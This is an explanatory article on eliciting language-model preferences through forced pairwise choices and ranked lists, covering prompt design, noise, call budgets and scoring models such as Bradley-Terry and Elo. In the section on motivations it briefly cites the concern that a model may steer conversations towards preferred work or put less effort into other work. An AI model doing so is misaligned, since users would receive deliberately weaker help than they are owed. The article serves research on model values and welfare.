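# Pairwise comparison and ranking as ways to measure the preferences of language models

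## What it means to elicit a preference from a language model

Preference elicitation is the measurement of what a person or a computer program tends to choose. Economists and psychologists have long used it to study people. More recently, researchers have applied it to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, which produce text in response to a written request called a prompt. The researcher repeatedly asks a model to choose between options, then uses its answers to compute a single ranking of all the options. An option can be nearly anything that fits into a sentence, such as a task, an event, a joke, or a person to save.

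The word "preference" has a narrow meaning in this work. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a disposition to choose one thing over another, which sets aside whether AI systems are conscious or feel pleasure. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) uses it to mean only that a model behaves as if an ordering of the options had produced its choices, without any claim about the internal mechanism. A model that is playing a character still has preferences in this sense. *Do LLMs have stable preferences*, a small study of two models and twelve tasks, includes the caveat that a model may be doing this. If so, the measurement describes the character, and it predicts the model's choices only while the model stays in character.

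### Two ways of asking

Suppose the options are five everyday tasks: writing a limerick about a cat, explaining how a mortgage works, planning a week of dinners, proofreading a cover letter, and converting forty temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius. A forced choice shows the model two of them and requires it to pick one:

> Which of these two tasks would you rather do?
> A: Write a limerick about a cat.
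> B: Convert forty temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius.
> Reply with one letter, A or B.

Five tasks make ten pairs, so a researcher who wants every comparison has to ask at least ten such questions. Measuring preferences through many forced choices is called pairwise elicitation. Ranking-based elicitation asks the model to order three or more options in one answer:

> Rank these five tasks from the one you would most like to do to the one you would least like to do: explain how a mortgage works, proofread a cover letter, write a limerick about a cat, convert forty temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius, plan a week of dinners.

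One reply to this question gives a result for all ten pairs, because each task on the list counts as preferred to every task below it. A question of either kind and the model's answer together count as one call.

Published prompts look much like these. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, describe two states of the world, ask which one the model would prefer, and tell it to answer with a single letter. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses the same wording in two versions, one that requires the letter immediately and one that lets the model reason first. For the ranking format, *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) labels each statement with a four-letter code, assigns the model a persona, and asks it to rank all the statements from most to least preferred. The prompt includes a warning in capitals not to list the codes in the order they appear.

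Asking a model open questions about what it likes works poorly because developers train models to hold back value judgments, so the replies tend to be hedged or evasive. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of film preferences, gives this as its reason for forcing a choice. Anthropic met similar hedging when it interviewed its model Claude Opus 5 about the model's own circumstances. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, Anthropic's published report on the model's abilities and safety, the model called its self-reports unreliable in 96.9% of responses and rarely took a specific position.

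A model forced to choose between two options has to return a letter even if it has no preference. In *Do LLMs have stable preferences*, both models often refused to choose between two disfavoured tasks when they could reply in free text. Allowing only the two options filled in those missing comparisons but risked biasing them. *Social Priors* (2026) lets the model opt out and fixes the score for opting out at zero, so every task's score is measured relative to opting out.

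Whether the choice has consequences also matters. The limerick question above yields a stated preference because nothing happens after the model answers. Wang and colleagues make the model carry out the task it picks and call the result a revealed preference; *Social Priors* copies the design. *Mind the Gap* (2026) uses the term more loosely. It compares stated choices between two abstract values with "revealed" choices in 3,000 written dilemmas, counting each action the model selects as a win for the values that support it. Wang and colleagues criticize an earlier study for treating choices in such hypothetical dilemmas as revealed preferences, because the model had no reason to think it faced a real choice.

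### Why a preference is a probability

A model given the same forced choice twice may return different letters, and one cause is sampling. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. If the letter A has a probability of 0.7, about seven in ten calls will return A. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Wang and colleagues ran all their models at temperature 1.0, which leaves the probabilities as the model computed them. At temperature 0, the model would return the more likely letter nearly every time, so a preference of 0.51 would look the same as one of 0.99.

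Wording is another cause, since a model may answer "Which would you rather do?" and "Pick one to complete" differently. The order of the options is a third, because many models show position bias, a tendency to favour an option based on its position in the prompt.

For these reasons, researchers record a preference as the probability of choosing one option over another, and estimate it by repeating the question while varying details that should not affect the answer. Suppose a researcher asks a model to choose between the limerick and the temperatures twenty times. The model picks the limerick in nine out of ten calls when it is option A, and in five out of ten when it is option B. The total is 14 out of 20, written P(limerick ≻ temperatures) = 0.7, where ≻ means "is preferred to". With only twenty calls, this is weak evidence that the model leans towards the limerick at all, because a fair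 coin comes up heads 14 or more times in 20 about once in every seventeen attempts.

Actual protocols add variations to this pattern. Chawla and colleagues present every pair in four wordings and both orders, sample each combination several times, and replace the letters A and B with random labels in case a model favours a letter. *Social Priors* reads the probabilities the model assigns to the two letters as its first token, so it needs only one call in each order. This method requires the letter to come first, so it doesn't work for a model that reasons before it answers.

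Averaging over both orders can also mislead. A model that always answers "A", whatever the tasks, picks the limerick in exactly half the calls, which gives a probability of 0.5. A model that reads both descriptions and has no preference also gets 0.5. Distinguishing the two requires the separate figures for each order.

### What a single ranking assumes

Turning such probabilities into one ranking requires assumptions, which can be stated in the terms of decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. For two options x and y, x ≻ y means that the chooser prefers x, and x ∼ y means that the chooser is indifferent. With repeated calls, x ≻ y can naturally be read as the model picking x more than half the time, and x ∼ y as the model picking each equally often. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent. They are transitive if x ≻ y and y ≻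 z together imply x ≻ z. For example, if a model with transitive preferences picks the limerick over the mortgage and the mortgage over the dinners, it also picks the limerick over the dinners. A model that picks the dinners instead has produced a circular triad, and no ranking of the three tasks agrees with all its choices.

Mazeika and colleagues call preferences coherent when they are complete and transitive. A researcher can then assign each option x a number U(x), called its utility, such that U(x) > U(y) exactly when x ≻ y. Only the order of the numbers matters at this stage, so utilities of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 describe the same preferences over five tasks as 100, 7, 3, 2 and 0. Converting probabilities to ranks also loses much information, because the limerick ranks above the temperatures whether the model picks it 55% or 95% of the time.

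Coherence is a demanding condition even for five tasks. Ignoring ties, each of the ten pairs can go either way, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of choice. Only 120 of them fit a ranking, one for each way of ordering the five tasks. A model that chose by coin flips would fit a ranking less than 12% of the time.

A forced choice between two options guarantees a kind of completeness, since the model must pick something, but it doesn't guarantee transitivity, and ten separate answers may well contradict each other. An ordered list guarantees both. No list can place the limerick above the mortgage, the mortgage above the dinners and the dinners above the limerick, so a single ranking looks coherent whatever produced it. To find an inconsistency using rankings, a researcher has to ask for several lists that share options and compare them.

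### Measuring how far two rankings agree

Such comparisons need a measure of agreement between two orders, and the usual one is rank correlation. It runs from −1, when one order is the reverse of the other, to 1, when the two are identical. Suppose that the forced choices and the single list gave these two rankings of the five tasks:

| Task | Rank from forced choices | Rank from one list | Squared difference |
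|---|---|---|---|
| Limerick | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Mortgage | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Dinners | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Cover letter | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Temperatures | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Kendall's tau is the number of pairs on which two rankings agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. The two rankings here agree on eight of the ten pairs and disagree on two (limerick against mortgage, cover letter against temperatures), so tau = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Without ties, Spearman's rho equals 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of options and S is the sum of the squared differences between each option's two ranks. Here S = 4 and n = 5, so rho = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

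The same two rankings thus have a tau of 0.6 and a rho of 0.8, so a tau from one study cannot be compared directly with a rho from another. Squaring the rank differences also makes rho more sensitive to a single large displacement. If the second ranking kept the original order but moved the limerick from first place to last, tau would be 0.2 and rho would be 0.

A high correlation between two rankings is weaker evidence of agreement when there are few options. A random shuffle of five tasks has a rho of 0.8 or more one time in fifteen, while a random shuffle of several thousand has a rho very close to 0. Wang and colleagues had twenty models rank ten kinds of question and found a median rho of about 0.79 between pairs of models. The figure was lower, around 0.5 to 0.6, for work tasks from nine sectors of the economy. Anthropic's comparison for Opus 5 covered 3,640 tasks, so chance had almost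 no effect on the result. Opus 5's ranking had an agreement of 0.88 with Claude Mythos 5's and 0.78 with Claude Opus 4.8's.

Researchers can also use correlation to compare a model's answers under different wordings of a question. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which the model made the same task comparisons under several wordings. Most of the resulting scores correlated with the original ones at 0.73 to 0.89, but the correlation fell to 0.48 when the model judged which task seemed most helpful. A researcher therefore cannot treat "most helpful" as another way of saying "preferred".

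### Who takes these measurements, and why

One group of studies looks for the values of models. Mazeika and colleagues worry that the danger from a capable AI system depends on its goals as well as its abilities, so they use forced choices to find out what those goals might be. Wang and colleagues give three reasons for studying preferences over tasks. A model may steer conversations towards work it prefers or put less effort into other work. Its preferences may clash with those of its users when it acts on their behalf. And its preferences may bear on whether AI systems have welfare, meaning interests that people ought to take into account.

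Developers also measure preferences for the last of these reasons. Anthropic publishes model welfare assessments in its system cards, and the Opus 5 card gives two purposes for measuring task preferences: to learn whether the model is likely to be satisfied with the work it gets, and to see how its character differs from that of other models. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, continues the practice. Outside Anthropic, *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) extends the approach from tasks to traits, and compares every pair of traits to find out which ones a model would prefer to have.

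In preference elicitation, the model chooses between options. A much better-known use of pairwise comparison ranks the models themselves. On Chatbot Arena, a public platform that *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) discusses, people compare answers from different models, and millions of their judgments are combined into a ranking of how good people find each model's answers. The mathematics is largely the same in both uses.

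The procedure works just as well on questions of fact. Chawla and colleagues had models choose the larger of two cities as well as the funnier of two jokes. Researchers can check the resulting order of cities against census figures. No such record exists for a model's preferences over tasks, so they can check an inferred ranking only against the model's own further choices.

The choice of method therefore depends on three questions. How many model calls does the method need, given that Anthropic's 3,640 tasks form more than 6.6 million pairs? How closely does the inferred ranking match the model's choices, including those it would make on pairs it was never shown? Are those choices consistent with any ranking?

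## How the number of questions grows with the number of options

The most direct way to rank options by forced choice is to ask about every pair, which is called a complete design. Each of the n options is paired with n − 1 others. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts each pair twice, so a complete design has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Doubling the number of options therefore roughly quadruples the number of pairs. For example, 25 options make 300 pairs, and 100 options make 4,950.

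A researcher who wants to cancel out position bias has to show each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of calls. Repeats multiply it again. If the researcher asks about each pair r times in each order, the total number of calls is

n(n − 1)/2 × 2 × r = n(n − 1)r.

Using several wordings of each question multiplies this total by the number of wordings. Reading the letter probabilities directly, as *Social Priors* does, reduces r to 1.

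### A complete design in practice

Autenrieth (*How AI Systems Think About Education*, 2026) used a complete design to find out what kind of teaching OpenAI's GPT-5.1 prefers. A panel of experts helped draw up 48 principles for the use of AI in education. Autenrieth then wrote three scenarios for each principle: one that followed it, one that was neutral and one that went against it. These 144 scenarios made 10,296 pairs. GPT-5.1 answered each pair five times in each order, which took 102,960 calls. With one scenario per principle, the same procedure would have taken 11,280 calls.

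Ten calls measure a single pair only coarsely. If the model is evenly split on a pair, the standard error of the measured proportion (the typical size of the sampling error) is √(0.25/10), or about 0.16. Reducing it to 0.05 would take 100 calls per pair, more than a million in all. Each scenario's overall win rate is much more precise, with a standard error of at most 0.013, because it is based on 1,430 calls across 143 pairs.

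A complete design also allows a check for circular triads, because it covers all three pairs in any group of three options. Autenrieth checked a random sample of such groups and found that 99.78% were transitive, where coin flips would give about 75%. GPT-5.1's choices therefore came close to fitting a single order. Most of the 10,296 pairs were unnecessary for finding that order, but Autenrieth could learn this only by asking about them.

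A complete design becomes impractical with thousands of options. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a ranking of 3,600 tasks, which form 6,478,200 pairs. At ten calls per pair, a complete design would need almost 65 million calls for one model.

### The fewest choices that can settle an order

Suppose a model's preferences are complete and transitive, and its answers always match them. How few forced choices could reveal its ranking?

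There are n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 2 × 1 possible orders of n options. A forced choice has two possible answers, so q forced choices have at most 2^q possible sequences of answers. Each sequence can lead the researcher to only one order. If there are fewer sequences than orders, some orders can never come out as the result, even if one of them is the model's true ranking. The researcher therefore needs 2^q ≥ n!, which means

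q ≥ log₂(n!).

Five tasks have 120 possible orders. Six forced choices have only 64 possible sequences of answers, so at least seven are needed to distinguish every order. For 25 options, log₂(25!) is about 83.7, so at least 84 forced choices are needed, compared with 300 for a complete design. This lower bound grows only slightly faster than the number of options. Going from 25 options to 100 multiplies the number of pairs by 16.5 but raises the lower bound from 84 to 525, a little more than sixfold.

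Merge sort, a standard sorting algorithm, comes close to this minimum number of questions. It splits the options into small groups, orders each group, and then merges them two at a time. In a merge, only the highest-ranked remaining option of each group can come next, so the researcher asks the model to choose between those two.

The five everyday tasks used earlier show how a merge works. Suppose the model has already put the limerick above the dinners and the dinners above the temperatures, and has separately put the mortgage above the cover letter. The merge then takes four questions:

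1. Limerick or mortgage? The model picks the limerick, which takes first place.
2. Dinners or mortgage? The model picks the mortgage, which takes second place.
3. Dinners or cover letter? The model picks the dinners, which take third place.
4. Temperatures or cover letter? The model picks the cover letter, which leaves the temperatures last.

The researcher never asked the model to choose between the limerick and the cover letter. But the model chose the limerick over the mortgage and the mortgage over the cover letter, so by transitivity the limerick ranks above the cover letter. The mortgage also ranks above the temperatures by transitivity.

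Merge sort ranks 25 options with at most 94 forced choices, and about 87 on average if every order is equally likely. The order of at least 206 of the 300 pairs is therefore inferred. Merge sort never compares a pair whose order follows from earlier choices, so it cannot detect a circular triad, and it returns a complete ranking even if the model's preferences have no consistent order.

Merge sort is also slower than one would expect from the number of calls. A researcher can send all 300 questions of a complete design at once, but in merge sort most questions depend on earlier answers. Even if the researcher merges separate groups at the same time, sorting 25 options can take 46 successive steps.

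### What noisy answers add

Real models do not answer with perfect consistency. In a separate test, Anthropic asked Claude Mythos Preview to choose between improvements to its own circumstances and outcomes such as saving a user several hours. Anthropic posed each choice 30 times, varying the wording and the order of the options. The model's answers differed from its majority answer 8% of the time, and the rate was below 24% for every model in the comparison.

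Suppose each answer in a merge sort of 25 options has an 8% chance of being wrong. On average, about seven of the 87 answers will be wrong, and the chance that all of them are right is less than one in a thousand. A wrong answer can also put pairs that the model was never asked about in the wrong order, because merge sort uses each answer to infer others and does not check them.

The obvious remedy is to repeat each question and take the majority answer:

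| Calls per question | Chance that the majority is wrong | Total calls | Chance of a fully correct ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 87 | 0.07% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 261 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.45% | 435 | 67% |
| 7 | 0.12% | 609 | 90% |

With five calls per question, merge sort already uses more calls than asking about every pair once.

Noise also raises the theoretical floor. An error-free forced choice supplies at most one bit of information, the amount needed to decide between two equally likely possibilities. If the answer is wrong with probability p, it supplies at most 1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). At an error rate of 8%, this limit is about 0.60 bits, so the floor for 25 options rises from 84 calls to about 140. At 24%, the limit is about 0.20 bits and the floor is about 408 calls, so even a complete design that asks about each pair once would not supply enough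 information to recover the order reliably.

Assuming a uniform error rate makes sorting look better than it is. A model might pick a limerick over a temperature conversion nearly every time but be almost evenly split between two kinds of poem. To be 95% sure that the majority answer matches the model's underlying tendency, a researcher needs about 15 calls if the model picks one option 70% of the time, about 270 at 55%, and nearly 6,800 at 51%. Sorting cannot avoid these close comparisons, because no chain of other comparisons can determine which of two neighbours in the final ranking is higher. The researcher has to ask about them directly.

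An exact ranking may therefore be a poor goal. If a model picks one task over another 51% of the time, their order has little practical meaning, and the thousands of calls needed to establish it would be wasted.

### Lists instead of pairs

A list of k options yields k(k − 1)/2 implied pairs, so a list of five yields ten. If every pair of options is to appear together in exactly one list, the number of lists is the number of pairs divided by the number of implied pairs per list:

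n(n − 1) / (k(k − 1)).

For 25 options in lists of five, this gives 600/20 = 30 lists.

Such an arrangement exists for 25 options. In a five-by-five grid of the options, the rows make five lists and the columns make five more. The other 20 lists are diagonals. Each diagonal starts at a cell in the top row and moves one, two, three or four columns to the right with each row down, wrapping around from the right edge to the left. The five starting cells and four step sizes give 20 diagonals. Any two options then share exactly one list, and each option appears in six lists.

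With 100 options, covering every pair takes at least 500 lists of five. Each option must appear with 99 others, four per list, so it must be in at least 25 lists. Because 99 is not divisible by four, some pairs must appear in more than one list.

The floor for lists follows from the same argument as before. A list of k options has k! possible answers, so it supplies at most log₂(k!) bits, and the number of lists must be at least

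log₂(n!) / log₂(k!).

Ranking a list of five options gives at most log₂(120), or about 6.9 bits of information. A full ranking of 25 options requires about 83.7 bits, so it takes at least 83.7/6.9 lists, which rounds up to 13. This minimum is based only on the amount of information needed, and the argument doesn't guarantee that any known procedure can reach it.

| Method | 25 options | 100 options |
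|---|---|---|
| Every pair, once | 300 | 4,950 |
| Every pair, five times in each order | 3,000 | 49,500 |
| Merge sort, at most | 94 | 573 |
| Floor for error-free forced choices | 84 | 525 |
| Lists of five covering every pair | 30 | at least 500 |
| Floor for error-free lists of five | 13 | 76 |

A ranking of five tasks implies ten pairwise preferences, but it gives less information than ten separate forced choices because it cannot reveal a circular triad, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the model mistakenly ranks one task too high, several of the implied preferences can be wrong at once.

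Longer lists reduce the count further. Ranking 100 options using lists of ten takes at least 25 lists, based on the information each list can provide, and at least 110 if every pair must appear together in some list. A single list of all 100 options takes one call. These savings depend on the model ordering long lists as reliably as short ones, which is doubtful.

### Leaving most pairs out

Researchers with many options usually ask about only some of the pairs. Anthropic computed scores for its 3,600 tasks over 50 "Swiss rounds". The name comes from chess tournaments with too many players for everyone to meet, where each round pairs players with similar results so far. If each task was compared with one other task in every round, there were 1,800 comparisons per round and 90,000 in total, about 1.4% of all pairs.

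Ordering 3,600 options without error takes at least 37,344 forced choices, so 90,000 comparisons are about 2.4 times the minimum. With 8% of answers wrong, the minimum would rise to about 62,500, and 90,000 comparisons would leave little margin for finding an exact order, especially since tasks with similar results are hard to order. Anthropic's main uses of the ranking do not need an exact order. The card correlates the scores with features such as difficulty and describes the 20 highest and 20 lowest tasks for each model, and neither depends on whether a task comes 1,700th or 1,710th.

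Sampling also let Anthropic vary the question by running the evaluation with the standard prompt and five alternative framings. If each of the six runs used 50 full rounds, they totaled 540,000 comparisons, a twelfth of what a single complete design would need.

Wang and colleagues chose their pairs in advance. They had 200 questions, numbered within ten categories of 20. They paired only questions with the same number. For example, they paired question 7 in one category with question 7 in each of the other nine. Ten categories form 45 pairs, so there were 45 × 20 = 900 pairs of questions out of a possible 19,900. They paired 180 work tasks from nine sectors of the economy in the same way, which gave 36 × 20 = 720 pairs out of 16,110. In both cases, they gave each model about 4.5% of the possible pairs.

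This block design works well for ranking categories, because it compared each pair of categories 20 times and each category appeared in 180 comparisons. It works much less well for ranking individual questions, because each question appeared in only nine comparisons. Even without errors, ordering 200 questions requires at least 1,246 forced choices, so the 900 answers could not have determined a complete order.

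The design also splits the questions into 20 separate groups of ten, with no comparisons between groups. If question 3 in every category happened to be unappealing, the data would not show it. Wang and colleagues note that comparisons of scores across groups depend on regularization, a part of the calculation that pulls all scores towards zero. Nineteen more pairs would have been enough to link the 20 groups, although a link based on one noisy answer is weak. Within each group, the design compares every pair, so the researchers could check all 120 sets of three questions per group, or 2,400 per model, for circular triads.

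Wang and colleagues also halved the number of calls by showing each pair in one randomly chosen order, rather than both, and estimating each model's position bias along with its preferences. This method assumes that the bias is equally strong for every pair, and it works poorly when the bias is extreme. On the work tasks, Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, favoured the first option by odds of 257 to 1, so most of its answers carried almost no information about the tasks.

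The two block designs required 1,620 forced choices per model, or 32,400 for all 20 models. Complete designs would have needed 22 times as many. A third experiment, in which models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, added 900 choices per model. All the study's model calls cost about $800 in total, or at most about 1.6 cents per forced choice.

### Why calls are not the whole cost

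Developers charge for the tokens a model reads and writes, and written tokens usually cost more. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At these prices, a forced choice with a 100-token prompt and a five-token reply would cost a tenth of a cent, and a study with as many calls as Autenrieth's would cost about $103. If the model wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, the same study would cost about $4,200.

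Making a model carry out its choice has a similar effect. Wang and colleagues allowed up to 4,096 output tokens per answer for models that do not reason first and 16,384 for those that do, but cut output off at 300 tokens for the work tasks to save money. They did not tell the models about this limit before the choice, so each model still had reason to expect to have to do the work.

Using ranked lists instead of forced choices reduces the number of calls more than the number of tokens. A forced choice contains two descriptions and compares one pair. A ranked list of k options contains k descriptions and implies k(k − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, which is 2/(k − 1) descriptions per comparison. Lists of five therefore need a tenth as many calls but a quarter as much description text. For 25 work tasks with descriptions of 500 tokens each, the 300 forced choices would contain 300,000 tokens of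 description, and the 30 lists would contain 75,000.

Reasoning can narrow the gap further or close it. Ranking a list of five replaces ten forced choices, so it saves output tokens only if the model writes less than ten times as much reasoning for the list as for one pair. A model that ranks the list by comparing its members two at a time could write nearly that much.

Repeating every question multiplies the number of calls by the same factor for both methods. With ten calls per question, 300 forced choices take 3,000 calls and 30 lists take 300. Correcting for position is harder with lists, because two options have only two possible orders while five have 120. Each list can be rotated so that every option appears once in every position. This takes five versions of each list, or 150 calls for 25 options, compared with 600 for showing every pair in both orders. Lists then need a quarter as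 many calls as pairs, rather than a tenth. Showing each list forwards and backwards takes only 60 calls and puts every option both before and after every other. But the third option of five stays in the middle both times, so any bias for or against the middle of a list remains.

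## How wins and losses become scores

Forced choices produce a table of wins and losses, usually with gaps where pairs were not compared. The simplest score is the win rate, the share of its comparisons that an option won. Win rates work well in a complete design, where every option faces all the others. When some pairs are missing, win rates can mislead, because an option that happened to face unpopular opponents gets a high one. Rating systems correct for this by estimating all the scores together.

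### One latent score per option

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the oldest model of this kind in 1927. Each option has a latent score, a fixed number that nobody observes directly. Whenever the chooser considers an option, its appeal on that occasion is a random draw from a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on the latent score. The option with the higher draw wins. If the draws are independent and every option has the same standard deviation σ, the difference between two draws is also normal, with standard deviation σ√2. The probability that option i beats option j is therefore

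P(i ≻ j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / (σ√2)),

where μᵢ and μⱼ are the two latent scores and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If σ is 1 and the limerick's score is one point above the mortgage's, the limerick wins about 76% of the time.

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry used a logistic curve instead:

P(i ≻ j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(λᵢ − λⱼ)).

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73%, two points to 88% and three points to 95%. If we write πᵢ for e^λᵢ, which statisticians call the option's worth, the formula becomes πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ). An option with a worth of 2 therefore beats one with a worth of 1 two times out of three. The two curves have nearly the same shape, so the choice between them rarely matters much, and most researchers use Bradley-Terry because it is easier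 to compute.

Both models give each option one latent score, whatever its opponent, and treat the noise in each comparison as independent. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) explains that, once the scores are known, the probability of one preference does not depend on any other. These are strong assumptions. Giving each option a single score rules out genuine circular triads, so the models treat any in the data as noise, and independence rules out a language model that copies its previous answer. Only differences between scores affect the probabilities, so researchers fix the zero point arbitrarily, often at the average score.

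### Fitting the scores to a table of wins

Suppose a researcher pairs up four of the everyday tasks and asks a model to choose from each pair 30 times, but never pairs the limerick with the temperatures. Each row below shows how many times that row's task beat the task in each column.

| | Limerick | Mortgage | Dinners | Temperatures | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limerick | – | 22 | 22 | not asked | 44 |
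| Mortgage | 8 | – | 21 | 25 | 54 |
| Dinners | 8 | 9 | – | 19 | 36 |
| Temperatures | not asked | 5 | 11 | – | 16 |

The standard method is maximum likelihood, which picks the scores that make the observed results most probable. For Bradley-Terry, these are the scores at which each option's expected number of wins equals its actual number. No formula gives them directly, so a computer starts with a worth of 1 for every option and adjusts the worths repeatedly until the expected and actual wins match.

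Here the worths settle in the ratio 8 : 4 : 2 : 1, from the limerick down to the temperatures. With these worths, the limerick should win 8/12 of its 30 calls against the mortgage, which is 20, and 8/10 of its 30 calls against the dinners, which is 24. The total of 44 matches the table, although the model picked the limerick 22 times in each pair. The mortgage has more wins than the limerick but a lower score, because it took part in 90 calls and the limerick in 60.

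The worths can also be used to predict the result for the missing pair. The limerick should beat the temperatures with probability 8/(8 + 1), or about 0.89. This prediction uses all the indirect comparisons between the two tasks, in which the limerick usually beat the mortgage and the dinners, and both of those usually beat the temperatures. A Thurstone fit to the same table gives about 0.90. The Bradley-Terry figure has a 95% interval of roughly 0.78 to 0.95 from sampling error alone. That interval assumes that the model's choices follow one score per task, and the table has no answers for the missing pair that would test this directly.

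### When the scores run to infinity

Now suppose the limerick had won all 60 of its comparisons. A score five points above the mortgage's would give it a 99.3% chance of winning each comparison between the two, and a score ten points above would give it a 99.995% chance. Raising the limerick's score always makes the observed results slightly more probable, so no finite score fits best. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) describes the optimum in such a case as an infinite score for the undefeated item.

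The same thing happens with groups. If the limerick and the mortgage never lose to the dinners or the temperatures, the gap between the two groups' scores grows without limit. Finite scores exist only if, however one divides the options into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Mathematicians call such results strongly connected.

A model whose answers fit one ranking without exception fails the condition completely, which is awkward for the study of preferences. Its first choice never loses, its top two never lose to anything below them, and so on down the list. The ranking is then obvious, but the distances between options have no finite estimate.

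The usual remedy is either a prior, which is an assumption made in advance that extreme scores are unlikely, or a penalty on large scores. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes that the most probable scores under a prior are the same as those from a penalized fit. One convenient prior, described in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022), has the same effect as giving every option one fictitious win and one fictitious loss. If the opponent in these fictitious games has a score of zero, and one option beats another in ten calls out of ten, its fitted probability of winning is 94% instead of 100%. With a hundred wins out of a hundred, the probability is 99.2%, so the prior matters less as real answers accumulate.

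A prior cannot supply missing evidence, however. If the researcher never compared any option in one group with any option in another, as with the 20 separate groups in the study by Wang and colleagues, the results contain no information about how the groups compare. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) adds a small fraction of a win to both sides of every pair that was compared. This method still has no unique solution when the groups are separate, which alerts the researcher to the gap. Adding fictitious games for every option produces a full ranking even then, but the prior alone determines how one group ranks against another.

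### From pairs to ranked lists

The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to ranked lists. It treats a list as a series of choices: the model picks its favourite from all the options, then its favourite from those left, and so on. At each step an option's chance is its worth divided by the total worth of the options still available. With the worths above, the probability of the order limerick, mortgage, dinners, temperatures is

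8/15 × 4/7 × 2/3 ≈ 0.20.

The reverse order has a probability of about 0.003. For a list of two, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

The Plackett–Luce model relies on Luce's choice axiom. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (2023) summarizes the axiom as saying that choosing one object over another does not depend on which other objects are present. If the axiom holds, the limerick task ranks above the mortgage task in two lists out of three, whatever else is on the list. A researcher could then combine forced choices and ranked lists in one fit. If the other options change how the language model compares the two tasks, the two formats will give different scores.

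Many researchers skip Plackett-Luce and use rank breaking, which splits each list into its implied pairs and fits Bradley-Terry as if each pair were a separate forced choice. In *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019), for example, the ranking b, a, c, d becomes six wins, three for b, two for a and one for c. The method works well for complete lists. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) found that the error bounds for rank breaking were comparable to those for a method designed for whole lists.

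Incomplete lists are riskier. According to *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016), splitting partial orderings into all their implied pairs can leave an error that more data won't remove. For example, suppose a researcher asks only for the least preferred of three tasks with worths of 4, 2 and 1, and counts a win over it for each of the other two. If the model follows Plackett-Luce, the first task will beat the second in about 73% of the implied pairs that compare them, however many answers the researcher collects. In a direct comparison, the model would choose the first task 67% of the time.

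Even with complete lists, the implied pairs are not independent, so the results look more precise than they are. If a one-off error puts the limerick last in a list of five, a Bradley-Terry fit treats its four losses as four separate pieces of evidence.

The size of the error is easy to calculate when the model has no preference among the k options. An option's number of wins in one list is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to k − 1, which has a variance of (k² − 1)/12. If the k − 1 comparisons were independent coin flips, as the fit assumes, the variance would be (k − 1)/4. The ratio of the first variance to the second is (k + 1)/3. For lists of five, the true variance is twice the assumed one, so the error bars should be about 1.4 times as wide. For lists of ten, they should be about 1.9 times as wide.

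By the same reasoning, when a model has no strong preferences among five options, one ranked list of them estimates their scores about as precisely as 5.4 independent forced choices, even though the list implies ten pairs. Using lists of five therefore reduces the number of calls needed for the same precision by a factor closer to five than ten.

Researchers can get valid error bars in several ways. One is to fit Plackett-Luce directly, using software such as the package described in *Modelling rankings in R* (Turner, van Etten and colleagues, 2018). This package adds comparisons with a hypothetical item so that every score and standard error is finite. Another way is to refit the scores many times on random resamples of whole lists, which keeps the pairs from each list together. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) uses a third method,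 splitting each list into pairs that share no option. Those pairs are independent under Plackett-Luce, but a list of five yields only two of them.

### Elo and the order of results

Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, designed his rating system for players who needed a new rating after each tournament. The United States Chess Federation adopted it in 1960. Elo's system uses the Bradley-Terry curve on a different scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1:

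E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400)).

E is the expected result for player i, and Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the two players' ratings. After each game, player i's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The constant K sets how far a single result can move a rating. A win therefore earns more points the less expected it was.

A Bradley-Terry fit is a batch calculation that uses all the results at once and ignores their order. Elo is an online method that updates the scores after each result, so the final scores depend on the order of the results. Suppose two tasks start at 1500, K is 32, and each wins one of two games between them. The winner of the first game rises to 1516 and becomes the slight favourite, so it loses more than 16 points when it loses the second. The task that won last therefore ranks higher, at about 1501.5 against 1498.5.

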